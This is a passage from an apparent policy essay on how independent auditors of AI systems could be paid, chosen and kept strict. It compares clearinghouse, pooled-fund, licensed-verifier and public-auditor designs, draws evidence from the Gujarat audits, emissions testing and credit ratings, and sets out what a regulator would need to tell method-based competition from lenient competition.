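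The main weakness is that paying the fees would be voluntary. Developers that expected a good result would be the most likely to join, and those that disliked strict auditors could leave, whereas factories in Gujarat had no such choice. A law could make the fees compulsory, or large customers could refuse to buy from developers outside the scheme.

The clearinghouse would also need protection from politicians. The proposal warns that recent Supreme Court decisions have made federal agencies less independent, and gives this as one reason to use private auditors under government oversight. But an administration that wanted to help a company could still pressure the office that assigns the auditors.

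Other plans would change only who pays. In June 2026, Anthropic called for government or pooled funding so that evaluators wouldn't depend financially on any one developer. Under a plan in Tech Policy Press, an independent manager would run a shared fund, partly to avoid antitrust problems when competitors pool their money. To qualify, assessors would need a good record of attacking AI systems and strong security of their own.

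Pooling developers' contributions helps protect an assessor that annoys one of them, but it helps much less if strict testing annoys them all, because they could cut their contributions together. A compulsory levy would solve this, as long as the developers didn't control how the fund spent it.

### Britain's plan for a profession

The British government has focused on assessors' skills. Its September 2025 roadmap for third-party AI assurance considered three ways to improve quality: certifying individual professionals, certifying the methods they use, and accrediting their firms. The government chose to start by certifying professionals and treats the other two as longer-term goals, according to the law firm Burges Salmon.

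The UK government launched an AI assurance consortium in June 2026 with BCS, the professional body for IT (Computer Weekly, *UK government launches AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium*, 2026). BCS says the first year's work is a code of ethics and a skills framework, which should lead to professional certification. According to techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step*, the National Physical Laboratory and the AI Security Institute lead on measurement, and techUK, a trade association, leads the industry advisory group.

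The government also announced an £11 million fund for new assurance tools. That is about 1% of the £1.01 billion that the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology estimates the sector added to the economy in 2024.

Better training would help where assessors don't know how to test an AI system, and many probably don't. But the Gujarat auditors who worked under both systems had the same skills at every factory, and they still reported less truthfully where the factory had hired them. A code of ethics might restrain some assessors, especially if breaking it could end a career, but the companies they assess would still choose and pay them.

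The main designs differ as follows:

| Design | Who approves assessors | Who chooses one | Who pays | If the assessor is careless | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat experiment | State regulator | Random assignment | Central fund | Lower pay in the second year | Ran for two years; random assignment adopted in 2015 |
| Regulatory markets | Government | The company | The company | Can lose its licence | Proposal |
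| California's IVOs | State agency | The company, if it wants one | The company | Can lose its designation; the company stays liable for harm | Law, with criteria due by 2028 |
| Clearinghouse | Federal clearinghouse | The clearinghouse | Developers, through opt-in fees | Answers to the clearinghouse | Proposal |
| British roadmap | Professional certification, planned | The client | The client | Existing law | Consortium at work, £11 million fund |

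### When public bodies do the auditing

A government can also employ the assessors itself. Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Public vs Private Bodies*, compared nine auditing systems, eight in the United States and one in the European Union, to find out when governments do this. They found that public bodies were more involved where:

- failures could badly harm outsiders;
- the risks were poorly understood;
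- checking a company's claims was expensive;
- auditors had to see sensitive information;
- a few companies dominated the market.

The researchers scored each industry from 1 (low) to 3 (high) on up to seven such factors and averaged the scores. Company accounts and radio devices, where private auditors do most of the auditing, both averaged 1.43. Aviation averaged 2.43 and nuclear plant cybersecurity 2.66, and public bodies are heavily involved in both fields.

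Advanced AI scored from 1.7 to 2.86, depending on how dangerous and concentrated the industry turns out to be. The lowest score is not far above that of radio devices and the highest is above that of nuclear cybersecurity, so the scores alone aren't enough to decide who should audit AI. Some of them also rest on rough substitutes, such as the number of news search results, which the researchers used to measure public concern.

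Stein and colleagues recommend dividing the work between public bodies and private auditors. Public bodies would run the tests that require access to a model's internal workings or could reveal how to misuse it. Private auditors under public oversight could assess a company's management and most of its security, and run simple benchmarks. Based on comparisons with other industries, the researchers estimate that a public body for a jurisdiction the size of the United States would need hundreds of auditing staff. The estimate was based on a $25 billion AI industry, and the industry has grown a great deal since.

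The study describes who audits but doesn't measure whether the audits work, which matters even when the auditor is public. The US Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing employees do much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX, and two of the aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. A public auditor doesn't need to please the companies it audits to keep their business, but it can still lack the staff to check what they say.

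### Whether competition improves tests or weakens them

Supporters of licensed verifiers expect competition to improve the tests. A verifier that finds a cheaper or more accurate method can win clients, so it has a reason to invest in research. It can also pay engineers more than a government can. Hadfield and Clark doubt that the public sector would build the necessary technology at all.

Hadfield and Clark's own account of China is a partial counterexample, because it shows that a state can set a pass mark quickly. By early 2024, a Chinese government-backed standards committee had turned the country's 2023 rules on generative AI into numerical tests. A model must refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions that it should refuse, and no more than 5% of a sample that it should answer. Hadfield and Clark say the effect on the quality and cost of AI systems is still unknown. The government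 also had a particular reason to hurry, since it wanted to control political speech.

Critics expect verifiers to compete by being lenient, and there is good evidence that this happens in other industries. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) studied 28 million vehicle emissions tests at more than 11,000 garages in New York State. Garages with more competitors nearby passed more cars and were more likely to lose customers whose cars they failed. *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) found that as Fitch took business from Moody's and S&P, the two older agencies' ratings rose and became worse at predicting defaults.

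Hadfield and Clark answer that the private regulators they propose would have to show good results to keep their business, unlike the garages and rating agencies. This is a fair reply for common failures such as bank fraud, because the government can sample transactions to find fraud that a verifier missed. The reply is much weaker for rare disasters. Suppose two verifiers have 20 clients each. Each of the strict verifier's clients has a 1% chance of a serious incident per year, and each of the lenient verifier's clients has a 3% chance. After five years, there is still a better than one-in-five chance that the lenient verifier's clients have had no more incidents than the strict one's.

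The problem is worse in frontier AI because there are so few developers. If six developers shared three verifiers equally, each verifier would have two clients and would lose half its income if one left, which would make it hard to stay strict. Competition therefore seems reasonable for hiring tools and customer-service chatbots, which have many vendors and frequent, visible errors. For the most dangerous capabilities, the case for a public tester or assigned assessors is stronger.

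A regulator that licensed competing verifiers would need to find out which kind of competition it had created. A rising pass rate wouldn't be enough, because both better systems and weaker tests would produce one. It would have to compare several things:

| Evidence | If verifiers compete on method | If they compete on leniency |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat checks of a random sample | Errors shrink and go both ways | Errors mostly favour the client, with many results just inside the limit |
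| Companies that switch verifiers | They leave for lower prices or faster work, whatever their last result | They leave after a bad result and pass elsewhere |
| Verifiers that find more faults | They keep or gain clients | They lose clients |
| Incidents after approval | They fall as more systems pass | They stay level or rise as more systems pass |

To collect this evidence, the regulator would need a record of every assessment a company starts, including those it abandons. It would also need the right to rerun tests on a saved version of the system, and compulsory reports of serious incidents.

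California's law gives its agency little of this so far. Each IVO must send the agency and the legislature a yearly report summarising its methods and any relevant changes in its governance or funding. The report doesn't have to include how many systems passed, which clients left, or what happened to approved systems afterwards. The agency could still ask for some of this information when it writes its criteria. If it doesn't, IVOs could become more lenient every year without the state noticing.
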